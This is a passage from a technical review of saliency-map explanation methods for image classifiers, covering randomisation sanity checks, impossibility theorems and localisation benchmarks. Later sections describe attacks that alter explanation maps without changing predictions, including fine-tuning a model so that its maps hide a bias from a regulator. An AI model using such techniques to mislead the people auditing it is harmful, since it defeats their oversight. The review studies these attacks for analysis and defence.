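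Training changes this only partly. The filters in a trained network don't respond to some patches, such as those without edges, so guided backpropagation returns the image with pieces missing. Nie and colleagues loaded VGG-16's trained weights up to its last group of convolutional layers and left the later layers random. The map was nearly the same as for the fully trained network. They also made an imperceptible change to a picture of a panda so that the network classified it as a busby, a type of fur hat. The plain gradient map changed greatly, but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed.

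Guided backpropagation therefore reflects which input patches pass through the network's learned convolutional filters, but not how the later layers turn those patches into a decision.

Sixt and colleagues found the same insensitivity in several other methods, for a different reason. Some, including one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), pass back only positive contributions. Each layer then multiplies the signal by a matrix with no negative entries, and a long product of such matrices pushes almost every starting signal towards the same direction.

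A 2 by 2 matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) shows how quickly repeated multiplication by a positive matrix can align different signals. It turns the perpendicular signals (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (2, 1) and (1, 2). A second multiplication gives (5, 4) and (4, 5), and a third gives (14, 13) and (13, 14). The cosine of the angle between them rises from 0 to 0.8, 0.976 and 0.997. If the two starting signals represent two classes, three layers nearly erase the difference in direction, and rescaling the map removes any difference in size. Negative entries can prevent this. For example, the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (1, 1) keeps the two signals perpendicular however many times it is applied.

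Sixt and colleagues used 200 ImageNet photographs to compare the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class. The two maps had an SSIM very close to 1 for the affected methods, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the other methods. Of the methods they tested that modify backpropagation in this way, only DeepLIFT, introduced by Shrikumar and colleagues, avoided the problem, because it lets positive and negative contributions affect each other. Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people had noticed the problem because the standard datasets show only one kind of object per image.

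Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) offer a newer theory that covers both groups of methods in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. They argue that all these methods discard terms that would pull the map away from the input, and that random weights don't disrupt this process. They predict that other kinds of damage should spoil the maps. When they set most of the later weights in VGG16 to zero instead of randomising them, the maps lost much of their content. Randomisation therefore affects these methods unusually little, and calling them "insensitive to the weights" is too broad.

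Zheng, Sang and Xu conclude that such maps show the information a network uses, not how much each pixel matters. Background details disappear from the maps of trained networks, which fits this conclusion. But if a map is the same for "cat" and "dog", a user cannot learn from it why the network preferred one to the other.

### What a resemblance to edges shows

The maps from guided backpropagation and its variants most resembled the edge detector's output. But the plain gradient, which passes the tests, can also trace edges. Adebayo and colleagues showed this for a network that applies a single 3 by 3 filter, then a ReLU, and sums the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby ReLUs are active. In a uniform region they are all in the same state, so the gradient is constant. At an edge the pattern of active ReLUs changes and the gradient changes with it, so the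 map shows the outline even if the filter is random.

A saliency map that looks like an edge map can still be faithful, since a network that recognises objects by their contours should have maps that show contours. However, Sixt and colleagues cite a study in which ImageNet classifiers labelled a cat-shaped picture with elephant skin as an elephant. If these networks rely more on texture than on shape, maps that mostly trace outlines probably leave out some of what the networks use.

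### Signs and black pixels

The first objection predates the full paper and answers a workshop paper by some of the same researchers. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018) reported that random and trained networks produce similar explanations. For Integrated Gradients on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the two sets of explanations stayed close to 1. In their reply, *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced the result to two choices in the analysis.

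One problem was that the comparison counted the black background, where Integrated Gradients with a black baseline always gives zero. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit image are black, so any two such maps agree on most of the image. If 80% of the scores are zero in both maps and the rest are unrelated positive numbers, the rank correlation is already 0.98.

The other was taking absolute values. Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, and the correlation of the absolute scores fell to about 0.4 once the output layer was random. It did not fall further because both maps contain the image as a factor. Two sets of random numbers multiplied by the same digit had a correlation of 0.42. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero even with the black pixels included. The total of the scores also fell towards zero along with the network's output, but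 rescaling the heatmap hides this.

Sundararajan and Taly say this shows only that the evidence against the methods was faulty, not that the methods are trustworthy. The full paper by Adebayo and colleagues also reports signed correlations, so the two sides largely agree about the numbers. They disagree about how much it matters that the pictures still look alike. The failure is in the unsigned heatmap rather than the scores behind it, but the unsigned heatmap is what many users see. Smilkov and colleagues found that dropping the signs often gives clearer pictures of ImageNet photographs, so users have a reason to choose the display that hides the change.

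### Why noisy maps score best

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the amount of change as a measure of quality. For two patches A and B with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_AB, SSIM is

SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂),

where C₁ and C₂ are small constants. They prove that if the means are fixed and the expected covariance is not negative, the expected absolute value of SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero. A program that ignores the network and draws fresh random numbers for each map achieves this. It would get close to the best possible score in a test of whether maps depend on the network.

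Less extreme cases have the same problem. Suppose a map is the sum of a fixed pattern, which does not depend on the weights, and noise that changes whenever the weights do. If the noise has three times the variance of the pattern, the correlation between the maps before and after randomisation is only ¼. Averaging the noise away would raise the correlation to 1, so the map would look worse on the test even though the pattern is the same.

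Balduzzi and colleagues' work on shattered gradients suggests that plain gradients of deep ReLU networks are noisy in this way. This noise comes from the weights, so a large change in the map after randomisation still shows that the gradients depend on the network, but not that they reflect it more faithfully than a smoother map does.

### What should stay the same

A faithful map may also change only a little when the network is partly randomised. Binder and colleagues write the network as g(φ(x)), where φ is the trained lower part and g is the upper part that the test randomises. If φ ignores a pixel, the output cannot depend on that pixel whatever g is, so a faithful map gives it a score of zero both before and after randomisation.

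In the simplest case, φ passes on x₁ and discards x₂, and g multiplies the result by a weight w. The gradient is (w, 0). Taking absolute values and rescaling gives the same map, (1, 0), for every nonzero w, and this map is correct because the output depends only on x₁.

They saw something similar in VGG-16 after randomising every layer above the twelfth. In the LRP maps, a lake surface, grass and skin were still marked irrelevant, while a hat and the outline of a fish stayed visible. In networks with skip connections, randomising a layer may change the output only a little. When they randomised one late convolutional layer in a ResNet-34, the logits for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original ones. The skip connection had carried the signal around that layer, so a map that changed completely would have misrepresented the network.

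Binder and colleagues add that strongly activated features tend to dominate the output even when the weights above them are random. Their theorem covers a single unit with two equally large groups of input activations, where every value in one group is at least ten times every value in the other. If the stronger group's total contribution is positive, the chance that the weaker group contributes more is about 3% or less. For whole networks, they rely on experiments.

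Zheng, Sang and Xu tested whether large activations explain the insensitivity of guided backpropagation and related methods. They computed maps from only the largest 10% of a layer's activations, then from only the smallest 10% above zero. For the higher layers of VGG16, the two sets of maps were equally close to the input image. Large activations therefore do not seem necessary for the effect, although they may still contribute to it elsewhere.

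### The disagreement with occlusion tests

Binder and colleagues found that the rankings from randomisation tests conflict with those from removal tests, which suggests that randomisation tests do not measure overall faithfulness. Using three ImageNet networks and 1,000 photographs, they replaced the patches that each method scored highest with blurred ones. The class probability fell substantially faster with guided backpropagation and several kinds of LRP than with the plain gradient, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients.

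This is good evidence against ranking methods by randomisation, but weaker evidence for guided backpropagation. Most ImageNet photographs contain one main object, and a map that outlines it will do well when someone blurs the highlighted patches, even if the map would be the same for any other class. Zheng, Sang and Xu similarly argue that the brightest pixels in these maps activate many units, so removing them disrupts the decision. Guided backpropagation also did no better than random in Hooker and colleagues' retraining test. Binder and colleagues call occlusion an imperfect criterion, but prefer it because it at least concerns the trained network that people will use.

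### The choice of task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a saliency method can fail a randomisation test because of the images alone. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a random network may respond to it as much as a trained one does, and similar maps for the two networks could both be correct. Yona and Greenfeld describe the task as a confounder because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers test.

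They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should look somewhere else:

- The network has to detect whether the bottom half of a digit is missing.
- An image contains a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. One network has to name the digit and another the shape.
- Two photographs stand side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determines the label.

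On all three tasks, guided backpropagation gave visibly different maps for trained and random networks. On the paired photographs, it highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both pictures for the random one. The plain gradient also passed the test. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer one method over the other, and that it may be too easy to pass to be very useful.

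Their evidence is mostly example maps, and they compared trained networks with completely random ones. This evidence is compatible with the finding that guided backpropagation ignores later layers, since training on the new tasks can change the convolutional filters, which do affect its maps. They did not run the test with permuted labels, but their argument extends to it. A network that memorises random labels for digits can still use only the digit, because the background is black in every image, so a map that highlights the digit would be correct there as well.

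### Repaired tests and recent use

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to remove the bias towards noise in two ways. Smooth MPRT (the letters stand for "model parameter randomisation test") averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing it, and randomises the network from the bottom up. Efficient MPRT avoids comparing maps pixel by pixel. It randomises the whole network and computes

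(entropy of the new map − entropy of the old map) / entropy of the old map,

where the entropy is that of a histogram of the scores. A positive value means that the map has become more complex, which they expect when a network no longer contains useful information.

Smoothing made the gradient-based methods look worse but barely affected guided backpropagation. On VGG-16, the largest gap in SSIM between methods narrowed from about 0.38 to 0.34. The efficient version of the test ranked guided backpropagation above both the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the original order. No method was best on every network and dataset, and in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a form of LRP ranked slightly below random scores.

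Hedström and colleagues also rated the tests, on a scale from 0 to 1, by whether their results stayed stable under small disturbances and changed under large ones. The original test never had the highest rating of the three in 16 comparisons. But all the ratings were between 0.52 and 0.74, and some of the differences were not statistically significant.

The efficient version cannot detect a change that only moves scores around the map, because a histogram does not record their positions. If randomisation moved every bright pixel from the dog to the background without changing the scores themselves, the result would be zero, the same as for an unchanged map.

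Recent papers mostly use the original test. *Playing the network backward* (2026) applies the cascading version to 565 photographs and compares the maps using HOGs and the rank correlation of absolute scores. It leaves out SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues, but this only partly answers their objection, since unrelated noise also has a rank correlation of zero. The paper also counts a blank map as having zero similarity to the original. That is sensible if the random network no longer responds to the image, but it gives the best possible score to a method that returns a blank map.

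*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) reports a low score of 0.051 for Ra-NEM, a method in which a second network produces the map from the first network's internal features. The paper presents this as evidence that the map depends on how the model works and not on a shortcut such as outlining the object. But the shortcut could also produce a low score. If the second network had learned only to outline objects, randomising the first network would scramble the features the second network receives, and the outlines would disappear unless the second network was retrained.

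Encoders trained without labels can't be tested by permuting labels, but their weights can still be randomised. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) applies the weight test to maps that explain the distance between two embeddings. Most correlations between maps from before and after randomisation were between −0.18 and 0.30, but randomising one particular layer by itself left a correlation of 0.92, which an average over layers would have hidden.

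### What passing and failing establish

Failing a randomisation test counts against a method if the randomisation changed what the output depends on and the comparison did not discard the part of the map that changed. The one-weight example above does not meet the first condition, and unsigned Integrated Gradients does not meet the second. Guided backpropagation's failure on VGG-16 meets both. Randomising the last layers changes the network's decisions but barely changes the guided backpropagation maps, so these maps cannot explain why the trained network chose one class over another.

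Passing a randomisation test shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way. A program that used the weights to seed a random pattern would pass, because its maps would change completely after every randomisation. A correct map for the wrong class would also pass. Sarpong and Commey therefore call the tests necessary but not sufficient, though passing is necessary only when the conditions for a meaningful failure are met.

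The result also depends on which layers the researcher randomises. All ten methods that Hedström and colleagues tested, including guided backpropagation, changed at least somewhat when the whole network was randomised, so all ten pass if any change counts as a pass. Ranking them would require knowing how much each map should change. That amount differs between images and architectures, and between maps of sensitivity and maps of contribution, which legitimately keep the image as a factor. Binder and colleagues accept the test as a check for whether randomisation affects a map at all, but not as a way to choose between two methods that pass it.

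## What a map leaves undetermined: theorems and constructed cases

A map can depend on the network's weights, as the randomisation tests require, and still not be enough to answer a user's question. Two networks can have different maps even if they give every image the same probabilities. It is also possible for two networks to have the same map but respond in opposite ways when the image changes. Researchers have proved that both can happen and built examples using standard networks and ordinary photographs.

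### Adding the same function to every logit

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, base an argument on the fact that the softmax depends only on differences between logits:

1. Adding the same function h(x) to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, because a factor of exp(h(x)) appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax and cancels.
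2. It also adds the gradient of h to the gradient of every logit.
3. Since h can be any function, a logit's gradient map can take any form without a change in how the network classifies images.

Suppose the two logits of a small network are z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = 0. The gradient of z₁ is (1, 0). Adding 5x₂ to both logits changes it to (1, 5), so the map now gives x₂ the higher score, although x₂ has no effect on either probability.

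Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, made such a change to VGG19. They added up the activations in the top left cell of the last pooling layer, multiplied the total by 10 and added the result to every logit. Grad-CAM maps of the logits then highlighted the top left corner, whether the target was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. Maps of the probabilities stayed the same. Further training would not remove the added term, because the training loss depends only on the probabilities. Lerma and Lucas therefore think something similar could arise by accident. They do not measure how large such shared terms are in ordinary networks. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, should discourage these terms.

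The altered map is still correct about the logit, which really does depend on the corner. The natural reply to Srinivas and Fleuret is therefore to choose a target scalar from which h cancels. The difference between two logits is one. It equals log(p₁/p₂), so its map concerns why the network favours one class over another. The log-probability of a class c is another, with the gradient

∇log p_c = the sum over the other classes k of p_k(∇z_c − ∇z_k).

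Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, proves that before the ReLU, the Grad-CAM map of a softmax probability p_c is p_c times the difference between class c's logit map and the probability-weighted average of all classes' logit maps. Subtracting this average can remove regions that support several classes. In a photograph of a cat and a boxer dog, a ResNet-18's logit map for "tiger cat" also highlighted the dog, but the probability map did not.

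At a single image, the gradients of p_c and log p_c differ only by the factor p_c, which rescaling the map removes. Consistent with this, *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) reports almost no difference between the two in Grad-CAM maps. The choice matters more for methods that add up gradients along a path, because p_c changes from point to point.

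The gradients of both targets nearly vanish when p_c is close to 1, because the weights p_k in the sum add up to 1 − p_c. Cai shows a photograph that a ResNet-18 labelled "axolotl" with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵, where the probability map failed to highlight the animal. Cai adds the logit to the log-probability to fix this, but that brings h back. The log-odds, log(p_c/(1 − p_c)), avoid both problems. Their gradient is the sum above divided by 1 − p_c, so the weights add up to 1 whatever the value of p_c, and h still cancels.

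Srinivas and Fleuret's second argument also applies to log-probabilities. Adding a ripple ε sin(mx) to the loss changes its value by at most ε but can change each derivative by as much as mε, and m can be arbitrarily large. This is the same construction as the rippled line. It is a weaker objection than the first because the two networks differ slightly and smoothing removes the difference, whereas the shared term h in the first argument can be a straight line, which smoothing does not remove.

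The shift argument therefore counts against maps of single logits, not against gradients in general. It does not apply to networks that turn each logit into a probability separately, as is common when one image can show several findings. It does affect removal tests, because h can change how far a logit falls. Srinivas and Fleuret advise tracking probabilities or accuracy in these tests for that reason.

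Benchmark performance does not settle whether the target should be probabilities or logits. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that CAM-type methods did better when explaining probabilities, while methods that integrate gradients did better with logits.

### Why logit maps still look sensible

Logit gradients often highlight the object, which is puzzling if they can be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a classifier's logits also roughly model the images themselves, with a higher logit for an image more typical of the class. The gradient would then show which changes make the image more typical, but not necessarily what separates the class from others.

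To test this, they trained versions of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One version had an extra training term that made its logits a better model of the images, and another had a term that made them a worse one. They then removed the lowest-scoring pixels and measured accuracy. The first version's gradient maps were better at identifying pixels that could be removed with little loss of accuracy, and the second version's were the worst. The first version's maps also identified such pixels for the ordinary network better than that network's own gradients did.

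That last result suggests that a map can do well in a removal test by showing where objects usually are, without describing the network being tested. The evidence for the typicality explanation is weaker, because penalising large gradients during training improved the maps about as much, and typicality scores from the ordinary network's logits were higher for noisy images than for real ones. Less noise in the gradients could explain much of the improvement.

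### The impossibility theorems

Choosing a better target scalar does not avoid the result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022). The result covers every method that is both linear and complete, whether completeness is against one baseline or an average over several. With a linear method, if f is a sum of functions that each use one feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

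Integrated Gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values.

Bilodeau and colleagues imagine a user who wants to know how the output behaves when one feature moves within a distance δ of its present value. The user has two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it falls. The user sees only the attribution scores and applies some rule, possibly with a random element, to decide whether to reject the first hypothesis. Two numbers describe how good the rule is:

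- Specificity is the lowest probability, over all models that fit the first hypothesis, that the rule keeps it.
- Sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models that fit the second hypothesis, that the rule rejects the first.

A user who ignores the scores and rejects with probability τ has a specificity of 1 − τ and a sensitivity of τ, which add up to 1. The theorem shows that no rule based on a complete and linear method can do better:

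specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

It assumes that at least part of the baseline lies more than δ away from the feature's value, and that the model class is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near x with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition.

The case of a single input variable shows why the theorem holds. With t = 0 as the baseline and t = 1 as the input, completeness fixes the attribution at f(1) − f(0).

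| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| min(3t, 2 − t) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| min(t, 3t − 1) | −1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The first two functions have the same attribution, but one is rising at t = 1 and the other is falling. Any rule based only on the attribution must treat them alike. If it rejects "rising" with probability τ, it is right about the first function with probability 1 − τ and about the second with probability τ. The third function equals the first everywhere above t = ½, yet its attribution is twice as large because it differs at the baseline. Adding more features doesn't remove the ambiguity, since a model can ignore them, and by linearity the remaining feature then gets the same score as before.

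The plain gradient distinguishes the first two functions but cannot distinguish t from min(t, 2.1 − t), which has the same slope at t = 1 and starts to fall at t = 1.05. It is also a poor guide to the effect of removing an input. For min(3t, 2 − t), extrapolating from the slope of −1 at t = 1 predicts that lowering t to 0 would raise the output from 1 to 2, but the output falls to 0. The attribution of 1 equals the actual decrease.

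In this example, the attribution is correct as a measure of contribution but fails as a measure of sensitivity. The theorem is a strong reason not to read a positive Integrated Gradients score as "more of this would raise the output", or a zero score as "the network would not react to a change here". It does not show that the scores are wrong as contributions.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP each have both properties in the theorem, which limits what a user can infer from their scores. Sarpong and Commey, however, describe the result as a proof that no attribution method can have a small set of desirable properties at once.

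Bilodeau and colleagues also state that the gradient always detects whether a model is sensitive to small enough changes. Their proposition is slightly too strong, because it uses one radius for all differentiable models. For any fixed radius, a model can be flat at the input x and still bend sharply just inside that radius. The claim holds if the radius can depend on the model.

### Whether trained networks are that perverse

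Specificity and sensitivity measure the worst case. Training does not select for networks that mislead the user, and networks like the second function in the table might be rare. Bilodeau and colleagues answer this objection with a calculation about averages and with experiments.

The calculation uses functions of the form axⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that the attribution has the opposite sign to the slope for between a quarter and a half of these functions whenever the average of xⁿ over the baseline lies between ½ and 1. That condition is not sufficient. With n = 2, the signs differ 31% of the time when the baseline is equally often −0.8 and 0.8, but only 2% of the time when it is fixed at 0.8. The error rate depends heavily on the baseline because the attribution behaves much like the slope when the baseline is close to the input.

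The experiments used ten networks trained on each of five tables of data and three image collections. The output was recorded as one feature at a time was moved by up to 10% of its range. Users had two tasks: to say whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the output, and to say whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs near x, did much better on some of the tables. On images, all the methods were close to guessing.

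These results show that the problem also occurs outside specially constructed functions. They are less informative about how people usually use saliency maps, which is to learn about an object or a region, because each feature in the image experiments was a single pixel. A method could rank regions well while being useless for individual pixels.

In networks with the CAM design, which are common, the logit is a linear function of the last feature maps. The richness assumption therefore fails, which gives Grad-CAM some protection. This protection does not extend to the pixels, because the layers between them and the feature maps are far from linear.

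Bilodeau and colleagues instead propose deciding exactly what one wants to know and querying the model repeatedly. For example, to find out whether a classifier reacts to a watermark, a researcher can change the watermark at random many times and watch the output. If a fraction q of such changes produces a reaction, n independent trials miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. A limit on how steeply the model's output can change with its input prevents q from being arbitrarily small.

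The number of model evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For a watermark of ten pixels and a model whose output changes no faster than its input, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect a 1% change in the output with over 90% sensitivity. A researcher who already suspects a specific feature needs far fewer. Kauffmann and colleagues, for example, tested a suspect logo by pasting it onto truck images.

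### Changing the map by changing the image

Maps can also change a great deal between two images that look the same. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for small changes to 512 ImageNet photographs that would alter the map but not the predicted class. In one picture, they moved the highlights from a trailer truck to a cloud above it. Even random changes of the same size, at most 8 per pixel value, left the new map sharing less than 30% of its 1,000 highest-scoring pixels with the original. This was true of plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, though Integrated Gradients was the most resistant to deliberate changes. In an example from *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018), the saliency map changed markedly while the probability of "bull mastiff" moved only from 0.7308 to 0.7307.

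Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can choose the new map. Their program adjusts the image to minimise

‖new map − chosen map‖² + γ‖new output − old output‖²,

where γ sets how strongly it protects the output. On VGG-16, they gave a photograph of a dog the map of a cat, and in another case produced a map containing the words "this explanation was manipulated". The attack worked on six methods, including guided backpropagation and LRP, and typically changed the output by about 0.001. Guided backpropagation had hardly reacted when Nie and colleagues attacked a network's prediction, so stability under that kind of attack is no protection against an attack on the map itself.

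Dombrowski and colleagues explain the effect geometrically. The images with a given output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, a short step along it changes the gradient's direction but not the output. The earlier function max(x₁, x₂) is an extreme case. Its surface for output 1 has a right-angled corner at (1, 1). The output is 1 at both (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1), but the gradient is (1, 0) at the first point and (0, 1) at the second.

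For a network with softplus functions, which are ReLUs with a rounded kink, they prove that

change in the gradient's direction ≤ βC × distance along the surface,

where C depends on the weights and β sets how sharp the kink is. A ReLU corresponds to an infinite β, so the bound gives ReLU networks no protection.

Ghorbani and colleagues accept that their attacks do not show the plain gradient to be wrong. Like the slope of the rippled line, it is correct at each image, and it changes because the network itself is fragile. But a doctor who wants to know which part of a scan led to a diagnosis needs an answer that also holds for scans that look the same. A correct gradient does not provide one if an invisible change moves the highlight to another organ.

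Dombrowski and colleagues base a defence on the geometric account. They compute the map from a copy of the network in which softplus functions with a small β replace the ReLUs. This largely restored the original maps, and the smoothed maps were much harder to manipulate, even for an attacker who knew about the defence. SmoothGrad worked about as well but needs many passes through the network instead of one. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the two methods are equivalent for a single ReLU unit and a suitable noise distribution. Both methods explain a smoothed function rather than the network in use.

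Training the network to be smoother avoids this mismatch. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) combines weight decay, softplus functions and a penalty on curvature, which keep the map nearly constant under small changes. Limiting only the steepness of the output would not be enough. For example, the function max(x₁, x₂) never changes faster than its inputs, but its gradient jumps where x₁ = x₂. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) nevertheless cites such a limit as a link between stable predictions and stable maps.

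### Changing the map by changing the weights

An attacker who controls the network can manipulate its saliency maps without changing the images. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019) describes a hypothetical developer who retrains a biased model so that its maps hide the bias from a regulator. Heo, Joo and Moon fine-tuned ImageNet networks with the usual classification loss plus a penalty for maps that differed from the ones they wanted.

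In one version, the penalty pushed Grad-CAM's highlights to the frame of the image. This succeeded on 97.3% of 10,000 test images for ResNet50, whose accuracy fell from 76.1% to 74.2%. Swapping Grad-CAM's maps for "African elephant" and "firetruck" in composite pictures worked less often, in 76.0% and 87.5% of cases respectively on ResNet50 and almost never on DenseNet121. Grad-CAM passes the usual randomisation tests, so a method can pass them and still be vulnerable to this attack.

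The retrained networks might have started using different evidence, in which case the new maps could be faithful. Heo and colleagues checked this for a DenseNet121 they had trained to hide its highest-scoring regions. Removing pixels in the order of the original map lowered the outputs of the original and retrained networks almost identically. Removing them in the order of the new map had less effect than removing them in random order. The retrained network therefore still seemed to rely on the old regions.

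The result for ResNet50 seems odd at first, because Grad-CAM at the layer that feeds the pooling shows exactly what each grid cell adds to the logit. Fine-tuning could still produce this result in at least two ways. It could make cells at the edge add the same amount to every logit, which the softmax cancels, or it could make earlier layers copy information about the object into those cells. A map of the difference between two logits would reveal the first change but not the second.

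An attacker can also exploit the fact that photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. Training controls the outputs on realistic images but has little influence on the slope in directions that lead away from them. Suppose that two pixels have the same value in every real image. The functions x₁ and 100x₂ − 99x₁ then give the same output on all real images. Their gradients are (1, 0) and (−99, 100), and with a black baseline their Integrated Gradients scores are (x₁, 0) and (−99x₁, 100x₁). Both sets of scores are complete. Both functions are linear, so smoothing would not change either map.

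One defence against this is to keep only the part of the gradient that points along directions in which real images vary. Here the only such direction moves both pixels together, so both gradients reduce to (½, ½). For real photographs, researchers have to estimate those directions, and the map will be only as good as the estimate. The reduced map also cannot describe what happens when someone covers only one pixel. With x₁ set to 0, the first network outputs 0 and the second outputs 100x₂.

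## What maps show about the evidence a network uses

A network's saliency maps can be ambiguous even if nobody has tampered with the network. If the map of a cow photograph highlights the grass, the network may rely on the cow and the map may be wrong, or the network may rely on the grass and the map may be correct. A map that highlights the cow is ambiguous in the same way.

| | The network uses the object | The network uses the surroundings |
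|---|---|---|
| The map highlights the object | Correct | Wrong, and falsely reassuring |
| The map highlights the surroundings | Wrong, and falsely alarming | Correct |

Comparing a saliency map with an annotated object shows whether the map highlights that object. People usually want to know whether the network uses the object, which they can infer from the comparison only if they already have reason to trust the map.

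A neater saliency map can be less faithful. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), Grad-CAM++ maps for a network that recognises hand signs fitted tightly to the fingers, while Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and a little beyond. When the researchers kept only the highlighted region, the network's confidence fell by an average of 97.4% with Grad-CAM++ and 53.7% with Grad-CAM. They conclude that the network uses the whole hand. This test favours maps that keep more of the image, but Grad-CAM also did better on deletion (0.081 against 0.110, where lower is better), which tends to favour sharp maps.

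### Pointing and energy

Two localisation scores are common. The pointing game looks only at the map's highest-scoring pixel and counts a hit if that pixel lies inside the annotated region. The score is the share of images with a hit. The other score uses the whole map:

energy inside the mask = the sum of the scores inside the mask / the sum of all the scores

The pointing score and the share of a map's energy inside a region both depend on how much of the image the region covers. If an object fills 60% of an image, a random point hits it 60% of the time, so a pointing score of 0.6 would be no better than chance. A completely even map would also have 60% of its energy inside the object.

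Nishankar and colleagues used both scores in their August 2026 benchmark, which applied 13 saliency methods to eight networks on the same 1,000 photographs. For the pointing game, they drew a box around each object, and random points landed in the boxes 61% of the time. For the energy score, they used the objects' exact outlines, which covered 18% of the image on average. The table gives both scores for some methods on three of the networks. EfficientViT-B2 is a transformer with linear attention, which takes less computation than the usual softmax attention, and VarGrad is the variance-based version of SmoothGrad.

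| Method | ResNet-50, pointing / energy | ViT-B/16, pointing / energy | EfficientViT-B2, pointing / energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.93 / 0.56 | 0.55 / 0.27 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.44 | 0.56 / 0.30 |
| VarGrad | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.76 / 0.40 | 0.92 / 0.57 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 / 0.46 | 0.85 / 0.40 | 0.92 / 0.45 |
| Plain gradient | 0.82 / 0.44 | 0.65 / 0.30 | 0.66 / 0.38 |
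| Chance | 0.61 / 0.18 | 0.61 / 0.18 | 0.61 / 0.18 |

The boxes make the maps look much more precise than they are. On Swin-B, a transformer with windowed attention, Grad-CAM had a perfect pointing score of 1.00, but only 51% of its maps' energy fell on the object. Nishankar and colleagues computed the energy score for six of the 13 methods, and none exceeded 60% on any network.

Grad-CAM's result on EfficientViT-B2 is worse than chance, which could mean that the map is wrong or that the network uses the background. Other methods suggest that the map is wrong. VarGrad and SmoothGrad peaked inside the box in 92% of the photographs, and occlusion, which does not use gradients, did so in 88%.

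The researchers' explanation is that linear attention flattens the final feature maps by letting every position draw on the whole image. They measured this flattening on 20 images. But positions in ViT-B/16 also draw on the whole image, and Grad-CAM scored 0.93 there, so a global receptive field cannot be the full explanation.

A method's rank on one network poorly predicts its rank on another. The pointing-game rankings had an average correlation of 0.35 between pairs of networks, where 1 means identical rankings. Near-ties could explain some of this disagreement, since eight of the 11 methods that apply to ResNet-50 scored at least 0.92 in its pointing game. But the energy scores are not bunched near the maximum, and the six methods' energy rankings on ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 still have a correlation of only about −0.1.

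Nishankar and colleagues also measured faithfulness correlation, the test that removes random sets of pixels. The averages for all methods and networks lay between −0.072 and 0.085, and the differences between methods were not statistically significant (p = 0.57). Both results probably reflect the settings of the test. Each image's correlation came from only 20 sets of 224 pixels, and each set covered less than half a percent of the image. Correlations between 20 pairs of unrelated numbers have a standard deviation of about 0.23, close to the 0.22 to 0.25 that the researchers observed. They had also taken the absolute value of every score, which turns evidence against the class into evidence for it.

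They recommend moving towards other measures, including localisation against known outlines, but localisation cannot replace a test of faithfulness.

### Larger networks and smaller targets

In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) tested whether larger networks have maps that fit the object better, as might be expected if they learn more meaningful features. They used 11 networks of 7 to 303 million weights, five explanation methods and three image collections. One of their two measures takes the highest-scoring pixels, as many as the object's mask contains, and reports the share that falls inside the mask. The other checks whether positive scores lie inside the mask and negative scores outside.

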